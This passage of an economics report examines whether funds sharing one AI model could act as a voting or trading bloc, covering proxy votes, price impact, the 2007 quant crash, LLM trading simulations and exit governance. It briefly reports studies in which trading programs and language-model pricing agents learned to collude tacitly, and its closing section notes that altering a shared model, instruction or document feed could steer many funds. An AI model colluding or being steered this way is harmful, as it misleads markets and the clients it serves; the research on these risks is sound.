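A controlling owner can make the bloc irrelevant. Some companies have dual-class shares, which give founders or other insiders more votes per share. Suppose a founder owns 15% of a company through shares with ten votes each, and all other shares have one. The founder has 150 votes for every 85 held by everyone else, or 64% of the total. Forty funds that together own 20% of the company have only 8.5% of the votes and can't change the outcome of an ordinary majority vote. Their votes would matter if a deal between the company and its founder required approval from a majority of the other shareholders, because the funds would have 24% of those votes.

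### What a winning vote achieves

Shareholders have the most direct power in a contested board election, because the candidates with the most votes win the seats. In an uncontested election, a director who fails to win a majority may stay on if the board rejects their resignation.

Mergers need shareholder approval too, but shareholders can usually only accept or reject a deal that the board has negotiated. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the default rule requires a majority of all shares entitled to vote, so a share that isn't voted counts against the deal. This makes a bloc much better at stopping mergers than at passing them. If 72% of shares are voted, opponents need only 22% of all shares to block a merger. A bloc with 20% of the votes cast has 14.4% of all shares, so the deal fails if about 13% of the remaining votes are also cast against it.

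Votes on executive pay are advisory under American federal law. Most shareholder proposals are also requests that the board can refuse, although shareholders can make some binding changes to a company's bylaws.

### How often votes are close

Most votes aren't close. Management's proposals won average support of 95.6% in 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026). The table shows how far the forty funds could move an average result if they went from voting in the same proportions as everyone else to all voting for the less popular side. The figure for proposals on political spending comes from Randall, and the others from the Harvard forum.

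| Type of proposal | Average support | Support if all forty funds take the less popular side |
|---|---|---|
| Management proposals, 2025 | 95.6% | 76.5% |
| Shareholder proposals on disclosing political spending, 2026 | 42% | 53.6% |
| Shareholder proposals on governance, 2025 | about 30% | about 44% |
| Shareholder proposals on environmental and social issues, 2025 | 11.6% | 29.3% |

The bloc would change the result only for political spending. But 76.5% support for a pay plan would mean 23.5% opposition, within the 20–30% range at which most boards change their pay policies.

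Averages don't show how many votes are close. Brav and colleagues counted 132 votes in the 2025 season in which support was between 40% and 60%. Eight Vanguard funds voted on 12,769 proposals at 1,241 companies that season, so close votes were probably about 1% of the total or less. Only 26 of those proposals concerned shareholder-nominated candidates in contested board elections. A bloc with 20% of the votes could also decide some votes outside the 40–60% range. For example, if a proposal passed with 69% support, including the bloc's, the bloc could have defeated it by switching sides.

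Smaller holders can also be decisive. At eBay in 2025, a shareholder proposal to make it easier to call special meetings failed with 49% support. Vanguard opposed it and cast about 15% of the votes, judging by the vote totals that Brav and colleagues report. At Tesla in 2024, Vanguard had less than 10% of the votes and supported a proposal for simple majority voting, which passed with 53%. If Vanguard had opposed it, support would have been about 43%.

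### The power of the large index managers

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are the closest existing comparison. They mainly run index funds, which hold shares in every company in a market index, so together they own large stakes in most big American companies. Brav and colleagues put their combined holdings at about 20% of the American stock market. The Harvard forum's review of pay votes gives 15–16% of the S&P 500, but also cites Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst's finding that BlackRock and Vanguard alone cast more than 20% of votes in 2021. If the forty funds always agreed, they would therefore have about as many votes as BlackRock and Vanguard.

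The law professor John Coates calls this concentration the "problem of twelve". According to Brav and colleagues, he fears that about a dozen people at the largest managers could come to control most of the economy. At Vanguard alone, a small team handles votes on about 170,000 items a year.

These managers seldom vote against boards. *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* (Goswami, 2025) reports that in 2025 Vanguard supported 8.6% of activists' candidates at Russell 3000 companies, State Street 11% and BlackRock 14%. All three also supported about 96% of pay plans at Russell 3000 companies, according to Georgeson's *2025 investor voting report*.

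A large shareholder that rarely votes against management may still have influence, since a board may drop a plan after a private conversation with it. Leech makes this point about powerful shareholders generally. But index managers also have reasons to hold back. Brav and colleagues note that companies are often their clients, and that rival funds tracking the same index share any gains from pressing a company. Political pressure also restrains them. In 2024, eleven states sued the three managers, alleging that their climate activism had reduced coal production and raised energy prices.

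Large fund managers don't always vote alike. In 2025, State Street opposed 10.7% of directors and Vanguard fewer than 5%, according to *Divergent Mandates* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). The ten largest managers as a group were more favourable to management than the next forty, a pattern Morningstar calls "the opposite of coordinated activity". That description fits the split between large and smaller managers, but the split is weak evidence about coordination within either group.

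The managers' blocks of votes are also becoming less unified. *The Big Three Shift Approach to Stewardship*, a 2025 memorandum from the law firm Wachtell Lipton, warns that the managers' changes to stewardship have made it harder for companies to understand their shareholders. BlackRock now has separate voting teams for its index and active funds, and Vanguard planned a similar split for 2026. Randall reports that more than 900 funds offered pass-through voting in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier.

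### What a model-based bloc would need to match them

A large manager usually casts all its votes the same way, so a group of funds that follows a shared model only some of the time needs more votes to have the same effect. If each fund follows the model half the time, reversing the model's answer changes half the group's votes on average, so the group would need 40% of the votes cast to match a manager with 20%. In general, the group's effective voting weight is its share of the votes multiplied by the square root of ρ, the correlation between any two funds' votes, provided that the shared model is the only reason the votes are correlated.

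The funds must also use the same model. If the leading provider supplies 40% of the funds, matching its share of business spending in Menlo's figures, and each fund follows its model half the time, reversing that provider's answer moves only a fifth of all the funds' votes. The funds would then have to cast every vote at the company to match a manager with 20% of the votes. If the provider had the leading consumer chatbot's 80.5% market share and the funds always followed its advice, they would need only about 25% of the votes. A bloc that nobody controls could form with fewer votes than these calculations suggest, because rival models often make the same mistakes.

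Opposition from the index managers would make the bloc less powerful. In Estin and colleagues' tests, AI systems gave activists at least some support in 63% of contests, while the index managers supported few activist candidates. If the managers cast 20% of the votes and always back the board, the other shareholders' average support for the rivals might fall from 40 points to 30. If the standard deviation stayed at 10, the forty funds would decide the outcome about 48% of the time instead of 68%.

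Finally, an index manager can use its votes to influence a board before a shareholder meeting. Its stake is public, and its staff can tell the board what changes would win their support. Forty funds that happen to share a model have no one who can make such an offer. To have the same influence, someone would have to be able to predict or change the model's answer, and the board would have to believe that they could.

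## How correlated trading moves prices

Forty funds that follow one model can affect a company by selling its shares as well as by voting at shareholder meetings. How far the price falls depends on how much they sell compared with normal trading volume and whether they sell at the same time.

### The square-root rule

Large investors rarely place a big order all at once. They split it into many small orders and spread these over hours or days. Researchers call the whole series a metaorder. Selling four times as many shares might seem likely to push the price down four times as far, but on average it pushes it down only about twice as far. The usual formula for this price impact is:

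price change ≈ Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Q is the number of shares the investor buys or sells, V is the total number of shares traded in a day, σ is the share's daily volatility, and Y is a constant close to 1.

*The "double" square-root law* (2025) describes the square-root law as one of the most reliable regularities found in markets in 30 years. The main evidence comes from Japan, where Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks*, surveyed the whole Tokyo Stock Exchange and found that the law held for stock after stock, although other features of trading varied a lot between them. *The "double" square-root law* also argues that the law has a mechanical origin, which would mean that even orders with no information behind them move prices, and that a bloc could move a company's share price without being right about the company.

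In *Co-impact* (2018), Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues tested what happens when several investors trade the same share on the same day, using records of about 7.7 million metaorders in American shares between January 2007 and June 2010. The data fitted a rule in which price impact depends on the square root of the net amount traded, after purchases and sales cancel out, however many investors are involved. The impact was not the sum of a separate impact for each order. Forty small funds therefore move the price as far as one large fund that sells the same total.

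The rule worked well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of the day's volume. It describes an average, and any single day can differ widely from it. Net orders explained only about 0.35% of the variation in daily price changes, partly because the records covered about 5% of all trading.

When an investor's trades coincide with other people's, even a tiny order may seem to move the price. In Bucci and colleagues' model, this apparent effect grows with the correlation between investors' orders. They also found the effect in their data, so institutions were trading alike long before they had language models. Some of the measured correlation is artificial, because the records couldn't link separate orders from the same investor. *Order flow and price formation* (2021), a review of this research, suggests that the main cause of the correlation is probably that institutions use similar strategies.

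### Forty funds sell the same share

Suppose a company's shares have a daily volatility of 2%, Y is 1, and each of the forty funds sells shares equal to 0.25% of a day's volume. If annual trading volume equals the number of shares outstanding, a day's volume is about 0.4% of the company's shares, so each fund is selling one five-hundredth of its 0.5% stake.

One fund selling alone pushes the price down by 2% × √0.0025 = 0.10%. If all forty sell on the same day, they sell 10% of the day's volume and push the price down by 2% × √0.10 = 0.63%. That is about six times the effect of one fund, although they sell forty times as much.

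If the funds sell on different days, other investors have time to absorb the earlier sales. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* assumes that 5% of the unabsorbed selling disappears each day. On that assumption, if a different fund sells each day for forty days, the price falls by 0.42%, a drop one-third smaller than if all forty sell at once. If the sales were many months apart, each would lower the price by little more than 0.10%, the effect of one fund selling alone.

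The last two rows of the table show the net order and price change if the funds buy or sell at random, with equal odds. Both figures are for a typical day, meaning one standard deviation from zero.

| How the forty funds trade | Net order, as a share of a day's volume | Price change |
|---|---|---|
| One fund sells, the others do nothing | 0.25% | −0.10% |
| All forty sell on the same day | 10% | −0.63% |
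| One fund sells each day for forty days | 4.4% still unabsorbed at the end | −0.42% |
| Each buys or sells independently | 1.6% either way | 0.25% either way |
| Each buys or sells, with ρ = 0.5 | 7.2% either way | 0.54% either way |

A loosely correlated bloc can still have most of the price impact of a unanimous one. At a correlation of 0.25, a group has half the effective voting weight of one that always agrees, but its trades typically have about 70% of the price impact, because impact grows roughly with the square root of trade size.

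Even a fall of 0.63% is well within a normal day's movement for this share. To move the price further, the funds would have to keep selling. Suppose they sell a tenth of their holdings, which is 2% of the company, at a rate of 10% of daily volume. The sale takes fifty trading days and leaves the price about 2.7% lower. The fall would be 3.6% if other investors absorbed 2% of the outstanding selling each day, and 1.6% if they absorbed 15%. Other investors could also take the selling as a sign of bad news and sell too, or decide that the shares were cheap and buy them.

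### August 2007

The best-known case of many funds trading alike came in August 2007, years before large language models, when a number of quantitative hedge funds suffered sudden, record losses. These funds used formulas to buy shares that looked cheap and to "short" others, meaning they borrowed shares and sold them in the hope of buying them back for less. Most were market-neutral: they roughly balanced purchases and short sales so that a rise or fall in the whole market would have little effect on them.

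Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, tried to explain why quantitative funds lost so much money that month. Press reports they quote say that one Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August, and that a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. In their explanation, the owner of at least one large portfolio had to liquidate it quickly, probably to raise cash or repay borrowing. Selling the portfolio's shares pushed their prices down, and buying back the shares it had shorted pushed those prices up. Other funds with similar portfolios lost money on both sides and then cut their own positions, which caused further losses and selling.

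Khandani and Lo couldn't see the funds' trades, so they simulated portfolios based on five well-known formulas, such as buying shares that are cheap relative to the company's book value (its assets minus its debts). Portfolios that favoured cheap shares had been losing money steadily since July. They used records of individual trades to locate two bursts of forced selling, one on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m.

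Khandani and Lo also simulated a market maker, a trader who buys when others want to sell and sells when they want to buy. The simulated strategy lost money that week but made money before and after. They infer that real market makers began to withdraw their capital on 8 August, which would have left fewer traders to absorb the selling. On 10 August the funds' strategies recovered sharply. The quick recovery suggests that forced trading, not news about the companies, had moved prices.

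The researchers call their account speculative and warn that all the evidence is indirect. They also came to doubt that the managers involved had known what was happening across the market. The funds seem to have formed a trading bloc without any agreement or central direction. They had similar holdings and reasons to sell, and their own investors bore the losses.

This kind of feedback can turn a small fall in prices into a large one. Suppose each 1% fall makes funds sell enough to cause a further fall of k%. The total fall, in percent, is 1 + k + k² + …, or 1/(1−k). A 1% fall therefore grows to 1.25% if k is 0.2, and to 5% if k is 0.8. Under the square-root rule, each extra sale moves prices less than the one before, so a spiral tends to slow down, but k can rise if market makers withdraw.

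Meng and Chen apply the same formula to AI. In their theory, shared signals alone make prices more volatile, but they amplify losses only if there is feedback. The feedback comes from models that learn from prices that their own earlier predictions have moved. Meng and Chen estimate that this feedback makes extreme losses 18–54% larger. The estimate depends on their indirect figures for AI adoption and correlation.

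### Varied models, one-sided orders

No one has records like Khandani and Lo's for funds that use language models, so researchers build artificial markets, where they can change one thing, such as the wording of an announcement, and observe every order. But they also decide who trades, what the traders know and how orders change the price, and the size of any effect depends on those decisions. They often use small or old models to save money. These studies are therefore better evidence that an effect can happen than of how much it matters in real markets.

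The layoff experiment by Li and Bandyopadhyay showed that orders can lack variety even when traders use different models. A third of the traders ran on Mistral in both cases, and the rest ran on Llama or Qwen. When an explanatory announcement replaced a factual one, the Mistral agents' share of orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%.

The change also reversed the direction of trading. Over thirty runs, the agents placed 54 more sell orders than buy orders after the factual version, and 55 more buy orders than sell orders after the explanatory one. The reversal came mostly from Mistral agents placing more orders, and hardly any of it came from agents switching between buying and selling. Mistral agents placed only buy orders under both versions, but the number rose from 21 with the factual text to 112 with the explanatory text. Qwen and Llama agents mostly sold under both.

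A model family's orders also don't show what all its agents think. When Mistral agents traded, they only bought, but the researchers found pessimistic comments in the reasons Mistral agents gave for not trading.

Agents that use different models can still offset one another's trades. In another test, the company announced that it would issue new shares. Adding interpretation to the factual announcement almost doubled the number of orders, from 66 to 129, but the excess of sell orders rose only from 26 to 29. Qwen agents sold much more, while Mistral agents bought more and Llama agents sold less. Under the square-root rule, only the net order affects the price, so the additional orders would have had almost no extra impact.

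In their much larger follow-up, the researchers added one favourable and one unfavourable comment to the facts of six new announcements, and repeated the test with different wording. In the main test, average net buying fell from about six shares per market to roughly zero. But the same model families gained and lost share under both wordings for only three of the six announcements, so it would be hard to use these results to predict which models will dominate trading after a given piece of news.

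The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the leading commercial models. In the layoff experiment, the researchers filled the market with so many standing orders that the price could hardly move, so the experiment measured the agents' orders and not their effect on prices. The explanatory text also described other traders' reactions, so the agents may have been responding to this extra information as well as to the text's tone.

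### Shared opinions and shared risk rules

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* uses a simulation to separate the effect of shared risk rules from that of shared models. It is an unreviewed preprint by Saurabh Kohli, an independent researcher who used an AI assistant to help write the simulation and the text.

Kohli's agents are simple programs, not language models. They manage clients' money in a market of 20 large American companies, with price histories drawn from 1990 to 2022. An agent's assessment of a company combines a part common to all AI providers, a part specific to its own provider and a part specific to the client. Half the agents also reduce their clients' holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% of agents cut holdings by half after a 15% loss.

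Kohli found that when AI-advised clients held 1% of the market, the agents' trading would push the whole market down by more than about 0.6% over five days only 1% of the time. That threshold rose to 1.4% when the clients held 5% of the market and 2.2% when they held 15%. It was no higher when one provider dominated. An agent that likes one company usually has to sell another to buy it, so its trades partly offset each other in the whole market, while the risk rules make agents sell everything at once.

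The preprint has thinner evidence for its other finding, that shared opinions crowd investors into or out of single companies. When the agents acted more forcefully on their opinions, extreme five-day moves in single shares grew from 3.9% to 4.9%, while market-wide selling hardly changed. This comparison varies how strongly agents act, not how many of them share an opinion. Among the more forceful agents, replacing the dominant provider with equal ones cut the extreme single-share moves by only 3%, which could be chance. Rival providers' opinions already have a lot in common in the simulation, so adding providers removes little of the shared trading. The effect on prices is smaller still because, under the square-root rule, a fifth less trading reduces the price impact by only about a tenth.

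Provider concentration has a clearer effect when something goes wrong at a single provider. Kohli made one provider's agents falsely pessimistic for five days and measured the market's largest fall. It was 1.05% when the provider served 80% of agents, 0.67% when it served 40%, and 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. The largest provider had eight times as many agents as one of the ten but caused about 5.7 times the damage, according to the preprint, so damage grew less than proportionally with share.

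When the same false pessimism reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2–1.3% no matter how many providers there were, as Ross and colleagues' analysis would suggest.

Kohli then tested several remedies. The table shows how each changed the extreme market-wide fall.

| Change | Effect on extreme market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2%, indistinguishable from zero |
| Random noise in each agent's opinions | no clear effect to +12%, depending on the amount |
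| Each trade spread over five days | −24% |
| Different risk settings for different clients | −52% |
| A cap on AI trading on unusually heavy days | −35% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost for clients, and it worked about equally well under fourteen alternative sets of assumptions. But in every version, no trader tried to profit from the agents' predictable selling. Real traders might buy the cheap shares and soften the fall, or sell before the agents do and make it worse. The combination also helped single companies less, reducing extreme moves in their shares by 33%.

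Kohli also replayed past crashes with AI-advised clients holding 10% of the market. These clients deepened the early 2020 crash, an actual fall of about 40%, by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower crash of 2008, they made the total fall about 1.5 points smaller, because they sold early and began buying again before prices reached the bottom. Automated risk rules therefore seem most dangerous when prices fall fast.

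### Less herding, but similar reasoning

The most reassuring evidence on AI trading is Hansen and Lee's herding experiment. Traders take turns trading an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can see what earlier traders did. Thirty-two finance professionals in London took part in the original version. In about 20% of decisions, they ignored their signals and either made the same trade regardless of the signal or did not trade. The AI agents did this in 0–9% of decisions, and when they traded against their signals, they went against the crowd.

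The agents' stated reasons make this result less reassuring for funds that share a model. In nearly two thirds of cases, the agents valued the asset from their private signal alone, at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. They largely ignored the information in other people's trades, even when following the crowd would have been profitable. They avoided herding because most of them reasoned the same way, so two agents with the same signal would usually have reached the same value.

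In the experiment, each agent had its own signal, but forty funds that give a model the same public documents are in effect giving it the same signal. The researchers say they were not studying monoculture and did not try to model a realistic market.

A fund could also change this behaviour through the instructions it gives its agents. In one version of Hansen and Lee's experiment, the agents never followed the crowd until they were told when doing so would be profitable, after which they followed it in 47% of decisions.

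In another variation, the researchers reversed the usual color convention, using red for good news and green for bad news, and explained this to the agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still traded the wrong way in every decision, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. Funds that all used the older model would have bought together on bad news. Both models are now well out of date, so this mistake may have disappeared, but it shows how a harmless-looking change in a data feed could turn many funds' orders in the wrong direction at once.

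Simulations with more realistic markets don't settle whether AI traders would make prices more stable. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that language-model agents in asset markets could produce many different price patterns, and that it was hard to predict whether a bubble would form. It also warns that agents trying to maximise their earnings may make prices more volatile. Hansen and Lee's simulation couldn't have shown these effects, because a fixed formula set the price after each trade and the agents traded one at a time for only eight rounds.

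## How far price pressure constrains a firm

When the forty funds sell a company's shares, the buyers pay the funds, and the company neither gains nor loses cash. A price fall of 0.63%, or even the 2.7% that a longer sale might cause, therefore constrains the company only if its managers, or people it depends on, act differently because of it.

### From the share price to the firm's decisions

*The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012) reviews research on how trading in existing shares affects companies. It gives two main reasons why such trading might affect them: managers' contracts often depend on the share price, and people inside and outside the company learn from that price.

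The cost of a lower share price is easiest to see when a company issues shares. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $50 each and wants to raise $500 million. It has to issue 10 million new shares, which leaves existing shareholders with 90.9% of the company. If the funds' selling has pushed the price down by 2.7%, it has to issue about 10.3 million, and existing shareholders keep 90.7%. The loss is small, and a company that can wait for the price to recover may avoid it.

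Managers also own shares. A chief executive with $20 million in shares loses $540,000 on paper when the price falls by 2.7%, but this matters little if she can't sell for five years and the price recovers within months. Edmans and Manso, in *Governance Through Trading and Intervention*, list other reasons for managers to care about the price, including their reputation and the threat of a takeover.

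A low share price makes a company cheaper to take over. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2012), in a separate paper also titled *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, estimated that a fall in valuation from the upper quartile to the lower one raises the chance of a takeover, which averages 6%, by 7 percentage points. Earlier studies had found only a weak link because prices rise when investors expect a bid, which hides the effect of low prices in attracting bids. That fall in valuation is probably far larger than any that forty small funds could cause by selling.

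Bond and colleagues note that share prices also influence credit-rating agencies, whose decisions have a large effect on how easily a company can borrow.

Finally, managers learn from the share price. A chief executive who announces an acquisition may cancel it if the shares fall, because investors may know something about the target or the industry that she and her bankers missed. But Bond and colleagues point out that even a rational manager can mistake forced selling for bad news. If the funds sell because their shared model undervalues the deal, the chief executive may cancel a good acquisition.

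A shared model can also make prices less useful even when it is right. Bond and colleagues distinguish a price that predicts a company's value from one that gives decision-makers information they need. Funds that feed a model the company's own published documents may help price its shares correctly, but its managers learn little that is new from that price.

| Route | More exposed | Less exposed |
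|---|---|---|
| Issuing shares | A loss-making company that needs cash soon | A company that funds itself from profits |
| Managers' pay | Managers who can sell their shares soon | Managers who must keep their shares for years |
| Takeover | A company with many small shareholders | A company whose founder controls the votes |
| Credit | A company with large debts due soon | A company with little debt |
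| Learning from the price | Managers weighing an acquisition in an unfamiliar market | Managers whose decisions depend on internal information |

A profitable company may even gain from the selling if it buys back its own shares. For $500 million it gets 10.3 million shares instead of 10 million, so each remaining shareholder owns slightly more of the company.

### The threat to sell

Shareholders can influence managers before anyone sells. Managers whose wealth depends on the share price have a reason to run the company well if they expect informed shareholders to sell in response to bad management. Economists call this governance by exit. In a survey that Edmans and Manso cite, 80% of institutions used it, while 66% voted against management and 55% held discussions with the board.

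Edmans and Manso showed that several shareholders who don't coordinate can discipline managers better, by trading, than a single large shareholder can. Traditional theories favored the single large shareholder because it gains most from disciplining managers. In Edmans and Manso's model, a manager first decides how hard to work. Informed shareholders, whose number is I, then see what the company is worth and place orders. Other investors also place orders for unrelated reasons, such as a need for cash. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price at the company's expected value.

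A lone informed shareholder holds back, because every extra share she sells reveals more of what she knows and lowers the price she gets for the rest. When there are several, each ignores the harm its selling does to the others' profits, so together they sell more. On average, the price reflects I/(I+1) of any change in the company's value. That is half with one informed shareholder, 80% with four and about 98% with forty. The manager's effort depends on the same fraction:

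effort = φα × I/(I+1) − 1

Here φ is the productivity of his effort and α is his shareholding. If φα is 10, his effort is 4 with one informed shareholder and about 8.8 with forty.

Dividing the shares among more holders also has a drawback, because each holder gains less from advising or monitoring the manager and so does less of it. In the basic model, if the manager's effort is five times as productive as the shareholders', the company is worth most with four shareholders.

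Sharing an AI model doesn't necessarily weaken governance by exit. In the basic theoretical model, all shareholders have the same information and still compete, because each wants the profit for itself. Cheap AI could even strengthen governance by exit. With forty informed shareholders, each earns only about 1/130 of what a lone informed shareholder would. That may be too little to pay an analyst but enough to pay for a chatbot, provided the chatbot finds information that the share price doesn't already reflect.

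Shared errors do weaken it. Edmans and Manso also solved their model for shareholders with imperfect information. If n is the variance of their errors divided by the variance of the company's value, the price reflects these fractions of a change in value:

independent errors: I / (I + 1 + 2n)

one shared error: I / [(I + 1)(1 + n)]

For forty funds with n = 1, the fraction is 93% if each fund does its own research and 49% if they all share a model. Forty funds that share a model therefore discipline the manager about as well as one perfectly informed shareholder. To reach 93%, the shared model would need an error variance about a twentieth as large as that of each fund's own research. The price also responds to the shared error as strongly as to a real change of the same size, so a manager can lose money because of the model's mistake.

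These formulas assume that the market maker knows how reliable the funds' information is. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that a trading mechanism that works with random traders may not work when traders are correlated. A market maker who mistook forty copies of one opinion for forty separate opinions would move the price too far.

Funds might also stop competing. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated informed traders as simple programs that learned by trial and error. Without agreeing or communicating, the programs learned to trade less on what they knew, which raised their profits and made prices less informative. If the forty funds did the same, the price would reflect less of what they knew, as it does with a lone shareholder.

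All the programs in the simulation used the same algorithm and settings. Forty funds may also be too many to exercise restraint together. In a different setting, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that language-model agents setting product prices charged 36% above a competitive benchmark in groups of three, but only 3% above it in groups of five.

The threat to sell is also hard to use for any purpose other than raising the company's value. The shareholders in Edmans and Manso's model sell when the company is worth less than the market expects. Funds that sold a sound company's shares to punish one of its policies would be letting other investors buy them for less than they are worth.

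### Who buys what the bloc sells

Investors who object to a company's conduct sometimes divest, meaning they sell its shares in protest. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) argues that divestment hardly affects companies, because other investors buy the shares. The price has to fall to attract these buyers, which raises the company's cost of capital, the return a new project must promise before investors will fund it. But Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that this rise is tiny.

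They compare a market in which everyone is willing to hold every share with one in which some investors refuse a targeted group of companies. The other investors then have to hold more of those companies than they otherwise would, and want a higher return for it. Berk and van Binsbergen's 2023 slides give an approximate formula for the rise in the targeted companies' cost of capital relative to other companies':

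rise ≈ 6% × V × γ/(1−γ) × (1−ρ²)

The 6% is the extra annual return that shares have historically paid over safe assets. V is the targeted companies' share of the market, 27% in the main estimate, and γ is the share of wealth held by investors who refuse to own those companies. In this formula, ρ is the correlation between the returns of the targeted companies and those of the rest, not between funds' decisions. This correlation is 0.93, so the two groups are close substitutes, and a small difference in expected return is enough for investors to swap one for the other.

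With γ at 2%, roughly the present level of socially conscious investing, the cost of capital rises by 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The same inputs give these results for larger blocs:

| Bloc's share of investable wealth | γ/(1−γ) | Rise in cost of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 1.2 basis points |
| 20% | 0.25 | 5.5 basis points |
| 50% | 1 | 22 basis points |

If a company required an 8% return on new projects, a bloc of objecting investors with half of all wealth would raise this to 8.22%. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that the bloc would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

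These estimates are for a bloc that refuses more than a quarter of the market. A bloc that refuses one company leaves other investors with far less to absorb. If a company makes up 0.1% of the market, is twice as volatile as the market and has a correlation of 0.5 with it, a bloc with 20% of all wealth would raise the company's cost of capital by only 0.45 basis points. This calculation uses the full version of the formula, which also multiplies by the ratio of the company's variance to the market's, which is 4 here.

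This result is compatible with a 2.7% price fall during a sale, because the square-root rule describes the price while the market is absorbing the shares and Berk and van Binsbergen's formula describes the effect that remains afterwards. If investors absorb 5% of the remaining shares each day, half of the price fall disappears in about 27 trading days.

Berk and van Binsbergen also studied companies that joined or left an index of socially responsible American shares between 2002 and 2021. They estimated that joining raised a company's share price by about 0.24%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

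*The impact of green investors on stock prices* (Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues, 2025) finds larger effects because it assumes that many investors won't buy what the objectors sell. Index funds don't buy more of a share when its price falls, so only active investors can absorb the selling. In one example from the paper's slides, green investors have 30% of the money, active investors 20% and index funds 50%. When the green investors gradually exclude the most polluting tenth of shares over ten years, those companies' cost of capital rises by 20 basis points and their share prices fall by 5.6%. The fall is 12% if green investors have four times as much money as active ones, instead of one and a half times.

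The same reasoning applies roughly to Berk and van Binsbergen's formula. If a bloc has 20% of all wealth and index funds have 50%, only the investors with the other 30% can buy what the bloc sells. Replacing γ/(1−γ) with 20/30 raises the estimate from 5.5 to about 15 basis points. Cheng and colleagues also find that the effect grows when the excluded companies are heavily exposed to the risks of a shift away from fossil fuels, presumably because other shares are poorer substitutes for them. Empirical estimates of green investing's effect are also disputed, and some are far larger than either model's.

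A price fall of 5.6% or 12% could matter to managers, but both figures are for investors with a lot of money who exclude the same companies for years. Forty funds that sell one company's shares on a model's advice, and might buy them back after its next update, would have much less effect. They would also give up their votes in the company. Berk and van Binsbergen think investors who want to change a company should buy its shares and vote, which takes less money than divestment.

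### When a company needs new money

Refusing to fund a company can constrain it more than selling its existing shares. A share that one investor sells goes to another, but a new loan or share issue may not happen if investors refuse to fund it. Bond and colleagues note that companies invest less when they have trouble raising outside money.

Berk and van Binsbergen think that refusal achieves little even here, because plenty of other investors can fund a profitable project. This is convincing for a large listed company, which can offer shares or bonds to the whole market, but less so for a start-up or midsize borrower that can approach only a few funders.

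In an invented example, a sound company asks for a loan from five private credit funds, which lend directly to companies much as banks do. Each fund would wrongly refuse 30% of the time. All five refuse in 0.24% of cases if they decide independently, and in 30% if they all follow the same model. If each fund follows the model half the time and otherwise decides independently, all five refuse in 3.5% of cases, about fourteen times the rate for independent lenders. If the company could ask twenty funds that follow the model half the time, all of them would refuse only about 0.005% of the time.

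Unlike a voting bloc, a lending bloc needs almost every lender to block a loan, because a single outside lender with enough money can make the whole loan. That lender can charge more, though, if it knows that the others have refused. The others may lend their money to a different borrower instead, so total lending need not fall even if the company they refused fails.

A refusal also does more harm when a company needs money soon. A start-up without profits may need new investment every year or two, and one failed round can close it. A borrower whose loan falls due must renew it, find another lender, sell assets or default. Funders also attach conditions, such as limits on further borrowing or a seat on the board. If they rely on the same model, they may ask for similar conditions, and a company that needs the money may have to accept them.

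## Steering many funds through one update or instruction

Someone who wants to use the forty funds' votes or trades against a company has to change something the funds share. That could be a vendor's default policy, the model itself, an instruction that takes priority over the client's own, a news feed or the documents the model reads.

### A vendor changes its default

In the season that ended in June 2024, ISS recommended voting for 61% of the environmental proposals voted on at companies in the Russell 3000, an index of American shares. A year later it recommended voting for 15%, according to Georgeson's *2025 Recap Full Proxy Season* (2025), a review by a firm that helps companies win shareholder votes. Average shareholder support fell from 21% to 15%, and none of the 72 proposals passed.

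The change was probably more sudden than these figures show. *Staying Alive* (Carter, Carlock and colleagues, 2026) reports that ISS backed 40% of environmental proposals at S&P 500 companies in 2024 and none in 2025. Georgeson's 2025 season began in July 2024. ISS backed that season's three most popular environmental proposals, which were at General Mills, Cracker Barrel and Constellation Brands, companies that normally hold their annual meetings between July and November. Much of the 15% may therefore date from 2024, before ISS changed its approach.

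ISS could make this change alone, and it would have applied from the next ballots, except where a client's own policy had rules on environmental proposals. Outsiders noticed quickly because consultants count ISS's recommendations every season. If an AI vendor rewrote its product's default voting instructions, consultants would find its recommendations much harder to count, because each one goes only to the client that asked for it.

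Outsiders may also be able to change a vendor's default by pressuring the vendor. Carter and colleagues link ISS's retreat to the political climate, including President Trump's executive order against proxy advisers. The order came in December 2025, too late to explain most of the retreat, but state governments were already acting against the advisers. A politician can pressure two advisers more easily than thousands of funds. That would change if AI makes it easier to start a rival adviser, as an official at US SIF, a sustainable-investing group, suggested to The Daily Upside.

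### How much of the fall ISS caused

ISS's change could explain the whole fall in support, but the same pattern would appear if the proposals had become less attractive and ISS and shareholders had turned against them for the same reasons. Proposals that both ISS and Glass Lewis backed won 31% support on average in 2025, the same as in Georgeson's *2024 Proxy Season Review* (2024). Those that both opposed won 12%, against 11% the year before. But the number that both advisers backed fell from 17 to 7, and the number that both opposed rose from 28 to 54.

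ISS's support rate fell by 46 percentage points. If each recommendation moved 25% of the votes, as Malenko and Shen found for executive pay, average support should have fallen by 0.46 × 25 = 11.5 points, but it fell by only 6. If ISS caused that entire fall, each recommendation moved about 13% of the votes (6/0.46), which is a rough upper limit on its effect.

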